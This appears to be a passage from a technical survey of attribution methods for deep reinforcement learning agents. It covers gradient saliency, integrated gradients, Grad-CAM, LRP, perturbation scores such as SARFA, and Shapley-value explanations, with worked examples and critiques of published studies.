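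If the advantage stream adds the same number to A for every action, subtracting the average A removes it and no Q value changes. A gradient of the raw A can therefore highlight a feature that has no effect on any Q value. Wang and colleagues' formula for the advantage map does not show this subtraction. An analyst can avoid the problem by subtracting the average before differentiating, or by differentiating the difference between two actions' A values.

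### Why a confident policy has small gradients

For a softmax policy with logits z, the log-probability of action a is log π_a = z_a − log Σ exp(z_b). Differentiating the last term with respect to the input gives each logit's gradient weighted by its action's probability, so

∇ log π_a = ∇z_a − Σ_b π_b ∇z_b

Because ∇π_a = π_a ∇ log π_a, the gradient of the probability itself is

∇π_a = π_a (∇z_a − Σ_b π_b ∇z_b)

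As π_a approaches 1, the weighted average in the bracket approaches ∇z_a and the bracket shrinks to zero. As π_a approaches 0, the factor in front does the same. With two actions, a and b, and p for the probability of a, the formula becomes

∇p = p(1 − p)(∇z_a − ∇z_b)

The table gives the number that multiplies the gradient of the logit difference, z_a − z_b, in each case.

| Probability p of the chosen action | Gradient of p | Gradient of log p | Gradient of the logit difference |
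|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 1 |

A policy that is 99 per cent certain has a probability gradient about 25 times smaller than an undecided one, even if its logits are equally sensitive to the input. This effect is called saturation. Switching to the log-probability of the chosen action hardly helps, because its gradient is scaled by 1 − p, where p is that action's probability. The gradient of the rejected action's log-probability is scaled by −p, so it stays close to full strength when the policy is confident.

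With two actions, all these maps have the same pattern on a given frame and differ only in brightness and sign. Rescaling each map to its own maximum removes the difference in brightness, while using one scale for a whole video makes frames where the policy is confident go dark. With more than two actions, the bracket is an average of the differences between a's logit gradient and each other action's, weighted by the other actions' probabilities, so the pattern may differ from the map for any single pair of actions.

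The gradient of one logit does not saturate in this way, but it includes the effect of anything that raises all the logits together, like the battery charge in the second robot's network. The gradient of the difference between two logits avoids both problems. A DQN's Q values do not pass through a softmax, so their gradients do not saturate in this way either, unless the analyst adds a softmax to turn them into probabilities.

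When a policy is 99.9 per cent certain of an action, a small probability gradient is accurate, because slightly changing a pixel has little effect on the probability. A feature with a small gradient can still matter, though, because removing it altogether could reverse the choice.

### Averaging gradients over many inputs

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both replace the gradient at a single point with an average. Chen and colleagues give one definition that covers both methods and the plain gradient, and apply all three to DQNs. The plain gradient uses only the actual observation, SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the observation, and integrated gradients averages them along a line from a baseline to the observation.

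SmoothGrad addresses the speckled look of plain gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues showed that a classifier's gradient can fluctuate sharply between images that look the same to a person. They add random Gaussian noise to the input n times, compute a gradient map for each copy and average the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise)

In comparisons by eye, noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 per cent of the input's range gave the clearest maps, and using more than about 50 samples made little difference. On an agent, M can be the gradient of any of the outputs above, and averaging over n samples takes n backward passes.

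SmoothGrad does not help when the input lies well inside a large flat region. With 10 per cent noise, the robot's door reading would have to fall by five standard deviations, from 1 to 0.5, before the gradient became nonzero. Averaging can also distort an attribution map for an action's probability. Suppose a two-action policy is 99.9 per cent certain on nine noisy copies of a frame and 90 per cent certain on the tenth. If the logit gradients are similar in size, the tenth copy contributes about ten times as much as the other nine combined. Averaging the gradients of the logit difference instead gives each copy equal weight.

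Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, does deal with flat regions. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the observation x, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the observation. For the robot, the baseline is a closed door with the other sensors unchanged. The gradient of Q(right) is 18 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so it averages 9. The door changes by 1, so it scores 9, which equals the drop in Q(right) that closing it would cause.

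The match follows from completeness, the property that the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′). At each point on the line, f changes at a rate equal to the sum of every feature's gradient times that feature's total change. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the full change in f. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues say takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

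The scores add up to the change in the agent's output between the baseline and the observation. For a DQN, that output is a Q value or the gap between two Q values, and for a critic it is the predicted return. For a softmax policy, it can be an action's probability, so features still receive credit when the policy is saturated at the observation. If a two-action policy goes from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.999 at the observation, the scores sum to 0.499. However, if the logit difference grows steadily along the line from baseline to observation, half of that total comes from the first 16 per cent of the line, where the policy does not yet strongly favour either action.

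The baseline for integrated gradients is harder to choose for an agent than for a classifier. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one where the output is near zero, such as a black image for an object classifier, so that the scores divide up the output itself. A policy's probabilities sum to 1 even on a black screen, so with four actions at least one has a probability of 0.25 or more. A critic's V may be unreliable on a black screen, because such a screen may never have appeared in training. The same is true of the dimmed screens between the baseline and the actual input. A pixel that equals its baseline also always scores zero, so with a black baseline, a black gap in Breakout's wall of bricks can't receive any credit.

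One solution for a critic is to use a baseline state whose value is zero by definition. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, train teams of agents with a shared critic that takes all their observations and actions and outputs one Q value for the team. They use the end of the episode as the baseline, because no reward remains there. Their path follows the states and actions of the actual episode, joining consecutive steps with short straight lines, rather than taking a single straight line. Each agent's share of the team's Q value is the sum of its features' scores, and the shares add up to the full Q value.

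Yang and colleagues use these shares to train the individual agents, and report strong results in battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The results support using the shares as a training signal, but don't show whether they explain the critic well. The critic computes its Q value from the current step alone, while the attribution also depends on what happens afterwards. It can therefore divide the same Q value differently in two episodes that pass through the same step and then diverge.

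### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM works with regions instead of single pixels. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced the method for image classifiers and captioning systems. It uses a convolutional layer, which turns the image into a set of feature maps, each a small grid showing where one learned pattern appears. The method has three steps:

1. Differentiate the chosen output y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
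2. Average these gradients over each feature map k, to get a single weight w_k for that map.
3. Add up the feature maps A_k with these weights, and set any negative totals to zero: ReLU(Σ w_k A_k).

The analyst then enlarges the result to the size of the screen. The output y is a Q value in a DQN, a logit or probability in a policy network, and the state value V in a critic.

The last convolutional layer is the usual choice, but it is poorly suited to small game objects. The layers that Wang and colleagues describe reduce an 84 by 84 screen to grids of 20 by 20, then 9 by 9, then 7 by 7. Neighboring cells in the last grid are 8 screen pixels apart, which is much more than the width of the ball in Breakout.

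Grad-CAM's final step, which sets negative totals to zero, also loses information that matters for agents. This step makes sense for a classifier, whose user usually wants evidence for the class. In a critic, however, an enemy that lowers V may be the most important object on the screen, and Grad-CAM gives it zero if its net contribution is negative. An analyst can recover that contribution by making a second map for −V.

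### Faint actor maps in A3C

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) compared six gradient methods on value-based and actor-critic agents. The agents were a dueling DQN and A3C on both Breakout and Seaquest, plus a recurrent dueling DQN with attention and an A3C agent with a memory layer on Seaquest. Three of the methods were the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU unit during the backward pass. The other three combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation in different ways.

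In both games, the gradients of A3C's actor were too small to see. For Breakout, Rosynski and colleagues also published versions with the gradients multiplied by 250. The critic's gradients were visible without scaling, for both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation.

Softmax saturation could explain the difference. With two actions, the softmax derivative peaks at 0.25 and is 250 times smaller when the policy is about 99.9 per cent certain. But Rosynski and colleagues do not give a cause or say whether they differentiated probabilities or logits. If they used logits, the softmax can't be responsible. The difference could also come from scale, since a probability never exceeds 1 while a value estimate can be much larger, like the average of 15 that Wang and colleagues found for their Seaquest agent. One could test these explanations by mapping the logit difference on the same frames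 and checking whether the probability maps are faintest where the policy is most certain.

Grad-CAM did produce visible maps for the actor. In Seaquest, it clearly highlighted the fish and the agent's submarine. This is compatible with saturation. With two actions, saturation multiplies all of Grad-CAM's weights by the same factor, so the pattern stays visible if the software rescales each map. In Breakout, the actor's map was inverted, highlighting the surroundings and leaving the ball and paddle blank. The ReLU step would cause this if the objects' weighted totals were negative.

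Rosynski and colleagues judged all the maps by eye. Across the agents, they found the plain gradient very noisy and guided backpropagation the clearest and most stable. Grad-CAM worked best on the first convolutional layer, which has the finest grid. Although guided backpropagation gives clear maps, it discards some gradients, so its output is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes.

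The maps were still useful for debugging. One faulty agent scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, so its rewards did not reveal a problem. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in its value stream, which led the researchers to two programming errors in that stream. Maps of other agents showed almost no gradient on fish outside a narrow band of water. Those agents had learned to stay at one depth and shoot sideways, and might fail if the fish came from elsewhere.

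The maps explained individual actions less well. Rosynski and colleagues expected Grad-CAM to pick out the particular fish the agent was attacking or avoiding, but they found no visible relationship between the highlighted objects and the action taken. This may be partly because, for the DQNs, they attributed Q values and the separate streams rather than differences between actions.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

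Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output's value as the total relevance. Working backward through the network, it divides each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions. A contribution is usually the lower unit's activation times the connection weight. The conservation rule requires the total to stay the same from layer to layer, so the features' scores add up to the output.

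Suppose a small network for the robot has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and no constant terms:

- h₁ = 1.5 × door + 1 × battery
- h₂ = 3 × door
- Q(right) = 3h₁ + h₂

If the door input is 1 and the battery input is 0.5, then h₁ = 2, h₂ = 3 and Q(right) = 9. h₁ contributed 6 of the 9 and h₂ contributed 3. The door supplied three quarters of h₁, so it gets 4.5 of the 6 and the battery gets 1.5. The door also gets all 3 from h₂. The final scores are 7.5 for the door and 1.5 for the battery, which sum to 9.

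Multiplying each feature by its gradient gives the same scores here. Sarpong and Commey list as a known result that one common version of LRP is linked to the gradient times the input in ReLU networks without constant terms. They treat the conservation rule as a modelling choice. Negative contributions show why, because rules that all conserve the total can then score the inputs differently. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of +3 and −1. The rule above gives its two inputs scores of +3 and −1, a rule that counts only positive contributions gives +2 and 0, and another common rule gives +4 and −2.

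The analyst propagates a Q value back through a DQN, or the state value V back through a critic. For a softmax policy, the analyst can start from a logit, but the total attribution then has no fixed meaning, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. Starting from the difference between two logits avoids this problem and requires only an extra output unit that subtracts one from the other.

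In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) apply LRP to DQN, PPO and two related algorithms, mainly to track how agents' reliance on objects changes during training. They propagate relevance from the output to the last hidden layer, keep the units that hold 90 per cent of it, and then propagate from each of those units to the screen. For Atari they use the rule that counts only positive contributions, except at the first layer, where they distribute relevance in proportion to the squared weights. This lets black pixels receive a share, which they would not get if their contribution were calculated as brightness times weight.

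Beylier and colleagues also computed plain gradients and SmoothGrad, but differentiated the last hidden layer instead of an output, which avoids softmax saturation. However, the actor and critic share this layer in their PPO agents, so the map is not specific to either one.

One study compared the methods on 50 agents for each of three versions of Pong. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and a perturbation method each placed more than 60 per cent of their total attribution on the background, while layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) placed the most on the balls, paddles and displayed scores. This makes LRP maps easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful to the network, since background pixels can affect it too. Some of the maps' sharpness may come from ignoring negative contributions.

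Sundararajan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Gradients and integrated gradients avoid this because they depend only on the function. A difference between two agents' LRP maps may therefore reflect how their networks compute the output rather than how the output depends on the screen. Beylier and colleagues gave all their Atari agents the same architecture up to the output layer, which reduces this risk but does not remove it, because networks with the same architecture but different weights can also compute the same function.

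## How do perturbation methods measure importance?

Perturbation methods change part of an observation, run the agent again, and score that part by how much the output changes. They use only the agent's inputs and outputs, so they work even when there is no gradient to compute. For example, Puri and colleagues explained a version of Stockfish that combines a heuristic evaluation of chess positions with a search over moves and is not differentiable end to end.

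The analyst records the output f(x) for the original observation, replaces one region, and records the new output f(x′). The region's score is the difference f(x) − f(x′), or another measure of how far apart the two outputs are. Repeating this for every region gives the attribution map.

Replacing a feature's value can change it by a large amount, so these methods can detect features that a gradient misses, such as the delivery robot's fully open door. But the score depends heavily on the replacement. Replacing the door reading with "closed" gives the door a score of 9, but replacing it with 0.6 gives a score of zero because the robot would still fit through.

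### What to put in place of a region

The oldest replacement for image pixels is a constant colour. Occlusion sensitivity, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced for image classifiers in 2014, slides a square patch of one colour across the image. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) object that a patch adds new colours and edges. They suggest that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. The problem is milder in Atari games. Huber and colleagues point out that black is close to the background colour in most of them, so a black patch roughly deletes whatever it covers. However, a black patch on Breakout's wall looks like a hole in the bricks, so its score measures the effect of missing bricks.

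Greydanus and colleagues prefer a local blur, which they interpret as adding uncertainty about position. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels, so the image shows only roughly where the ball is. A smeared ball never occurs in the game either, so the network may respond to it in ways that training didn't shape. Blurring also leaves a region of uniform colour unchanged, so the middle of a large plain object scores close to zero even if removing the whole object would change the agent's action.

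Removing a whole object comes closest to testing what a person would ask about, but the analyst has to find the object first, and the resulting state may be impossible in the game. Puri and colleagues never remove a king from the chessboard, because the rules require one, and they note that the same procedure could delete the paddle from Pong. Legal positions can also be misleading. For example, removing white's queen can change the predicted outcome far more than it changes the choice of move.

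All three replacements remove information, so they are poor at showing when the absence of something matters. In chess, a move may work because a square or file is empty. Puri and colleagues say that scoring the importance of that empty space would require adding pieces rather than removing them.

An analyst also has to decide how many past frames to change. If the analyst deletes an enemy from only the newest of an Atari DQN's four input frames, the input shows an enemy that suddenly disappears, and the agent can still infer its position from the three older frames. Deleting the enemy from all four frames removes that clue and all information about the enemy's movement.

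### Squared changes in the policy and the value

Greydanus and colleagues developed their method for A3C agents, partly because they found gradient maps of such agents hard to read. For each chosen pixel (i, j), they mix the current frame I with a blurred copy of it, A:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

Here ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and A is I after a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. M is a Gaussian mask centred on (i, j) with a variance of 25. Its value is close to 1 at the centre, about 0.6 5 pixels away and about 0.01 at 15 pixels. The region around (i, j) therefore comes mostly from the blurred copy, and the rest of the frame hardly changes.

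They then run the network on I′ and compare its outputs with the original ones. If z_a is the logit of action a, the actor's score for that location is half the squared change in the logits, added up over all actions:

S_π = ½ Σ (z_a − z_a′)²

The critic's score is half the squared change in the predicted value:

S_V = ½ (V − V′)²

They used logits because maps based on the softmax probabilities were less sharp. Softmax saturation would explain this.

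The change in the logits approximates the gradient in the direction of the blur. A plain gradient covers every possible change to the pixels, including many that have no physical meaning. Greydanus and colleagues hypothesize that restricting the direction makes their maps easier to interpret.

Squaring makes every score positive, so an enemy that lowers V can look the same on the critic's map as a prize that raises it. Squaring also exaggerates large effects, because doubling a change quadruples its score.

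The maps helped with debugging. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the agents played poorly, several partly trained agents seemed to track the corridors they had cleared rather than the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the rewards and notice that an agent received zero when a ghost caught it, so it had no direct penalty to learn from.

Their interpretation of a strong Pong agent is less well supported. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to a predictable opponent and no longer needed to watch the ball closely. But they blurred only the current frame, and the network's memory layer had already processed the ball's earlier positions. The map therefore shows only that the agent could do without the ball's pixels in that frame, not that it ignored the ball. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory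 Not Explanatory*, argue more generally that explanations based on saliency maps are often unfalsifiable.

Greydanus and colleagues also shrank the contents of the agent's memory by 1 per cent and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball touched the paddle. They call this result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

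### Object saliency

A grid of blurred spots cuts across objects, and the reader has to decide which object a bright patch belongs to. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score whole objects instead. They find them by template matching, in which software slides a small picture of an object across the screen and marks the places where it fits best. They made these pictures by hand for each game. They then paint over one object at a time with the background colour and compute

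w = Q(s,a) − Q(s_o,a)

where a is the chosen action and s_o is the screen without the object. A positive w means that the object raises the return the agent expects from a, and Li and colleagues call such an object "good". A "bad" object has a negative w, because the Q value rises when it disappears.

The meaning of w depends on the rewards used in training. Clipping every positive reward to 1 would make rewards of different sizes hard to tell apart, so Li and colleagues divided the rewards by the largest one in the game. Their own agents also receive extra input channels that mark where each kind of object is, so explaining these agents requires removing the object from those channels as well as from the picture.

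Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, tested these maps on 40 people, using a value-based agent that played Ms. Pac-Man. In one task, participants watched a five-second clip and judged whether three saliency maps came from it. They were right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a harder task, they watched a clip and predicted the agent's next move using either saliency maps or ordinary screenshots. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the maps (58.0 per cent) and the screenshots (56.5 per cent).

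The results differed greatly between situations, which the average does not show. In one of the ten prediction trials, Pac-Man could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards pellets. Three quarters of the screenshot group expected it to turn left, while 60 per cent of the saliency group correctly predicted that it would go down. In another trial, the screenshot group did significantly better. The study therefore shows that people can connect the maps to what happened in the game, but it does not show that the maps generally help them predict what the agent will do.

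Object saliency attributes a single Q value, so it explains the return the agent predicts for one action. It doesn't explain why the agent chose that action over others, although Li and colleagues present it as a way to explain why an agent took an action.

### SARFA

Puri and colleagues designed Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA) to explain a single chosen action. In chess, they wanted to avoid highlighting a white queen that changes the value of every move, or a black pawn that changes only the value of an alternative move. SARFA leaves the choice of perturbation open. Puri and colleagues remove pieces one at a time in chess and Go, and use Greydanus and colleagues' blur in Atari games.

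The first part of the score measures what they call specificity. It is the drop in the softmax probability of the chosen action â when the analyst removes the feature:

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

The second part measures relevance. They leave out the chosen action, apply a softmax to the remaining Q values, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the distributions with and without the feature. They convert this into a measure of similarity:

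K = 1/(1 + D)

K equals 1 if removing the feature leaves the other actions' relative values unchanged, and it approaches 0 as those values change more. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two parts:

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

When Δp and K are both positive, their harmonic mean is at most twice the smaller of the two, so a feature scores well only if both are reasonably high.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, so anyone reproducing the method can get a different K depending on which paper they follow. Puri and colleagues measure the divergence of the perturbed distribution from the original one, while Huber and colleagues measure the divergence of the original from the perturbed one. In board games, the softmax covers only moves that are legal both before and after the analyst removes a piece. Removing the piece that makes the chosen move makes that move illegal, so the formula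 gives the piece no score. However, one published SARFA map highlights a queen that makes the chosen move, so the software presumably has a separate rule for this case.

### Why the scores disagree

The table applies all three methods to the DQN from the earlier example, which has Q values of 10.0 for left, 10.5 for right and 9.0 for stay. It uses these Q values in place of logits in Greydanus and colleagues' formula, as Huber and colleagues do for their DQNs.

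| Feature removed | New Q values | Half the squared change | Object saliency | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6.0, 6.5, 5.0) | 24 | 4.0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | (10.4, 10.1, 9.0) | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| C | (9.0, 10.5, 10.0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |

The squared-change score ranks A first, C second and B last, although the agent chooses a different action only when B is removed. SARFA gives a nonzero score only to B.

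Removing A lowers all three Q values by 4. The squared-change score counts this shift once per action, so it is ½ × (16 + 16 + 16) = 24. In a game with 18 actions, the same shift would score 144. SARFA's softmax cancels the shift. Object saliency counts the shift once, so it rates A ten times as important as B, while the squared-change score rates A 150 times as important.

C outranks B because the squared-change score covers every action. It includes the changes to left and stay, even though the chosen action, right, keeps the same Q value and the same lead over the next-best action. SARFA gives C a score of zero because left and stay swap Q values exactly, so the probability of going right doesn't change.

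The squared-change score has the same weakness on a real softmax policy. In the second delivery robot, replacing a battery reading of 0.8 with 0 lowers both logits by 0.8. The battery then scores ½ × (0.64 + 0.64) = 0.64, although the policy does not change. Subtracting the average change from each logit's change before squaring fixes this. In the DQN example, this correction reduces A's score to 0 but leaves B at 0.16 and C at 1, so C still ranks above B, the feature that decides the action. The corrected score is suitable for measuring what affects the policy as a whole, but not for explaining one action.

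### How Puri and colleagues tested SARFA

Most of the evidence for SARFA comes from chess. In a study with 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, each player tried to solve 15 puzzles with an average difficulty of 1800. Each puzzle appeared either without a saliency map or with one from SARFA, from Greydanus and colleagues' method, or from object saliency.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved correctly | Average time |
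|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

SARFA's maps raised players' accuracy by almost 16 percentage points over no map, while the other two methods lowered it. Puri and colleagues write that the object saliency maps were marginally better than no map, but in their table, players solved less than half as many puzzles with them as without a map. They report no margins of error for these figures, so the precision of the comparison is unclear.

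The researchers also built a set of 100 puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and a majority vote settled disagreements. SARFA matched the experts' choices better than either rival. Its area under the curve was 0.92, meaning that a piece the experts had marked scored higher than an unmarked one about 92 per cent of the time. The harmonic mean of Δp and K also did better than either one alone, or their average, geometric mean or minimum. SARFA's score stayed at 0.92 in two separate tests, one removing a random piece that the experts considered unimportant and the other removing one that SARFA considered unimportant.

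Both tests measure whether the maps match or help human chess reasoning. Huber and colleagues point out that, for the puzzle set, this is not the same as matching the agent's reasoning. A program may find the right move for reasons that no expert would give. The puzzle experiments don't rule this out, since every puzzle has one correct move that the experts already understand.

The evidence from Go and Atari consists of example pictures, with no measurements. In one Go position, the MiniGo agent plays a black stone to start capturing four white stones that threaten three of its own. SARFA highlights those white stones and the black ones around them, while Greydanus and colleagues' method highlights almost every stone on the board. SARFA's maps are also more concentrated in Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders. A concentrated map is easier to read, but an agent may depend on many parts of the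 screen.

Puri and colleagues state that they assume access only to the agent's Q function, but they took their Atari agents from Greydanus and colleagues, who had trained them with A3C. A3C agents output logits and V, not Q values, and Puri and colleagues do not say in their description of the experiments what they used in place of Q in the formula.

### Where SARFA's formula fails

K is a weak filter. Suppose that removing a feature E changes the Q values to (10.0, 10.5, 12.0). The value of going right stays the same, but staying becomes the best action, much as removing the black pawn improves a rival bishop move. Puri and colleagues want such a feature to score low. Here Δp is 0.38 and K is 0.55, so E scores 0.45, higher than B's 0.30. In an environment with only two actions, K has no effect. Only one action remains after leaving out the chosen one, so its softmax probability is always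 1, which makes D 0 and K 1.

It is also debatable whether E should score low, since the agent goes right partly because E makes staying unattractive. E is the best available answer to "why right and not stay?" SARFA's definition of relevance is suitable for explaining what makes a move good, such as the tactic behind a chess move, but it can hide why the agent rejected the alternatives.

For Q-networks, SARFA scores depend on the scale of rewards because the method applies a softmax to the Q-values, and K makes the effect harder to predict. If all rewards are ten times larger, B's score rises from 0.30 to 0.97, while E's falls from 0.45 to 0.17. The ranking of the two features reverses, even though the greedy agent behaves as before. A softmax policy avoids this problem because its logits already produce the probabilities with which the agent acts. SARFA is therefore easier to interpret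 on a policy-gradient agent than on the Q-functions it was designed for.

The formula also fails when Δp is negative, meaning that removing a feature makes the chosen action more probable. Removing a distracting enemy could easily have this effect. Puri and colleagues say that scores lie between 0 and 1, but they give no rule for this case. With K = 0.5, a Δp of −0.4 gives a score of −4, a Δp of −0.5 makes the denominator zero, and a Δp of −0.6 gives +6. A feature that strongly discouraged the action would then appear to be the most important reason for it. The simplest fix is to set the score to zero when Δp is negative, but this hides the fact that the feature counted against the action. Reporting Δp and K separately preserves that fact and avoids the division.

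### What each method needs, and what it costs

Perturbation methods don't need access to the weights, but they do need the right output.

| Score | DQN | REINFORCE, GRPO | A3C, PPO with discrete actions | DDPG, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared change, actor | Q values in place of logits | Logits | Logits | The actor's action or mean action |
| Half the squared change, critic | The highest Q | Needs a new V network | V | Q for a fixed action |
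| Object saliency | Q of the chosen action | Needs a new Q network | Needs a new Q network | Q for a fixed action |
| SARFA | Softmax of Q, at a stated temperature | Action probabilities | Action probabilities | Only over actions the analyst picks |

Li and colleagues say that object saliency can be added to any deep reinforcement learning model. An analyst can mask an object for any agent, but in an A3C agent the resulting change has to be measured in V or in a logit, so the score no longer measures what the object adds to the value of the chosen action. For DDPG and SAC, the analyst must keep the original action fixed when rerunning the critic, or the score will mix the effect of the missing object with the effect of a new action.

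The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of regions perturbed. Replacing each position of an 84 by 84 screen separately takes 7,056 passes through the network, plus one for the original. Greydanus and colleagues save time by blurring around every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame and enlarging the result, which takes 256 passes plus the original. In an A3C agent, each pass returns both the logits and V, so the same passes produce both the actor's and the critic's maps. Iyer and colleagues count 2k passes for object saliency with k objects, but k + 1 are enough if the analyst stores the original Q value.

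SARFA adds almost no computation to the perturbation method when one pass returns the outputs for all actions, as in a DQN or a softmax policy. A critic that takes the action as an input needs a separate pass for each action, so scoring k features with m sampled actions takes m(k + 1) passes. Stockfish searches over moves for each evaluation, which is usually far slower than one pass through a small network.

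Changing one region at a time can miss redundant features. Suppose the delivery robot has two door sensors, and its network outputs Q(right) = 9 if either reads "open" and 0 otherwise. When both read "open", replacing one reading with "closed" leaves the output at 9, so each sensor scores zero, although replacing both would reduce the output to 0. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA has the same limitation.

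RISE and LIME, two methods first built for image classifiers, change many regions at once. RISE multiplies the image by random masks and gives each pixel roughly the average output over the masks that kept it. If each of the robot's readings has a 50% chance of being kept, both door sensors score 9, because the output is 9 whenever either one is present. The battery scores 6.75, even though the network ignores it, because at least one door sensor is present three quarters of the time. So only the differences between RISE scores are informative. LIME divides the image into patches of similar pixels and deletes random combinations of them. It then fits a simple model, usually a linear regression, to predict the output from which patches are present, and uses the model's weights as the scores.

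Both methods need many random samples. Huber and colleagues report that both were especially slow to compute, and they limited every method in their comparison to settings that produced a map within three seconds. At three seconds each, maps for 1,000 game states take 50 minutes.

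## How do Shapley values separate behaviour, return and prediction?

Changing one feature at a time gave each of the delivery robot's two redundant door sensors a score of zero, although the robot needs at least one of them to read "open". Shapley values avoid this problem by adding the features one by one, in every possible order, and averaging each one's contribution. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants.

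### The Shapley value and its four axioms

A cooperative game consists of n players and a characteristic function v, which assigns an outcome v(C) to every group C of players. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a company whose employees are the players and whose profit is the outcome. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

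The sum covers every group C that does not include i. The second bracket is the amount i adds by joining C. The fraction in front is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of C join before i.

For the robot, the players are the two door sensors and the battery. Let v(C) be Q(right) when we replace every door reading outside C with "closed". Then v(C) is 9 if C contains at least one door sensor and 0 otherwise. Whichever door sensor joins first adds 9, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in half of the orders, so each scores 4.5, and the battery scores 0.

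Shapley showed that this is the only way to divide the outcome that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the difference between the outcome with all players and the outcome with none. Integrated gradients have the same property under the name completeness.
- Linearity: if we add two games together, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the separate games.
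- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every group get the same score.
- Nullity: a player that adds nothing to any group scores zero.

Nullity doesn't follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues write that it does. Splitting the total equally among the features satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it would give the robot's irrelevant battery a third of the 9.

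Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's score for the gap Q(right) − Q(left) is its score for Q(right) minus its score for Q(left). An analyst who has the scores for every action can therefore explain a choice between any two actions by subtracting them. Scores for softmax probabilities cannot be found by adding or subtracting the scores for Q values, because softmax is not linear.

Someone must first define the game by choosing which of an agent's outputs to divide among the features and what the agent does when a feature is missing. The Shapley axioms then determine the scores.

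### Three games for one agent

Beechey and colleagues introduced the SVERL framework (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) in 2023 and extended it in 2025. The players in each of its games are the features of a single state s, and the games differ in their characteristic function.

The behaviour game divides up the probability of an action a. Here v(C) is the probability that the agent takes a when it knows only the features in C. A policy network doesn't specify this number, so SVERL averages over the states that look the same as s on the known features:

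v(C) = Σ p(s′|s_C) π(a|s′)

The weight p(s′|s_C) comes from the steady-state distribution, which describes how often the agent visits each state under its own policy. It is the fraction of the agent's time in states matching s_C that is spent in s′. If no features are known, the average covers every state the agent visits. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other policy using only the features in C is closer to the original policy, in mean squared error, than this average.

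The outcome game divides up the expected return. Here v(C) is the expected return from s when the agent acts on the averaged probabilities every time it visits s and follows its normal policy everywhere else. The environment does not change, so hiding a feature can alter the return only by changing the agent's actions. This avoids the problem with estimating Q in a simulator, where blanking out a pixel left the reward and the next state unchanged. In the outcome game, hiding the pixel may change the action and therefore the reward.

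The prediction game divides up a forecast of the return. Its v(C) is the average value estimate over the matching states. The estimate may come from the agent's own critic or an outside observer.

| Game | Number assigned to a set of known features | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, discrete actions | Average probability of the action | The policy and a record of the states it visits |
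| Behaviour, continuous actions | Average of the policy's mean action | The policy and a record of the states it visits |
| Outcome | Return when the policy sees only those features at this state | The policy and its environment |
| Prediction | Average predicted return | A value estimate and a record of visited states |

The behaviour and outcome games don't require a critic, so an analyst can use them on any family of agents. The analyst runs the policy to find which states it visits, and runs the altered policy to measure its return. For a DQN without exploration, the policy gives probability 1 to the action with the highest Q value and 0 to the rest. The behaviour game averages these probabilities over states, so the analyst doesn't need to apply a softmax or choose a temperature.

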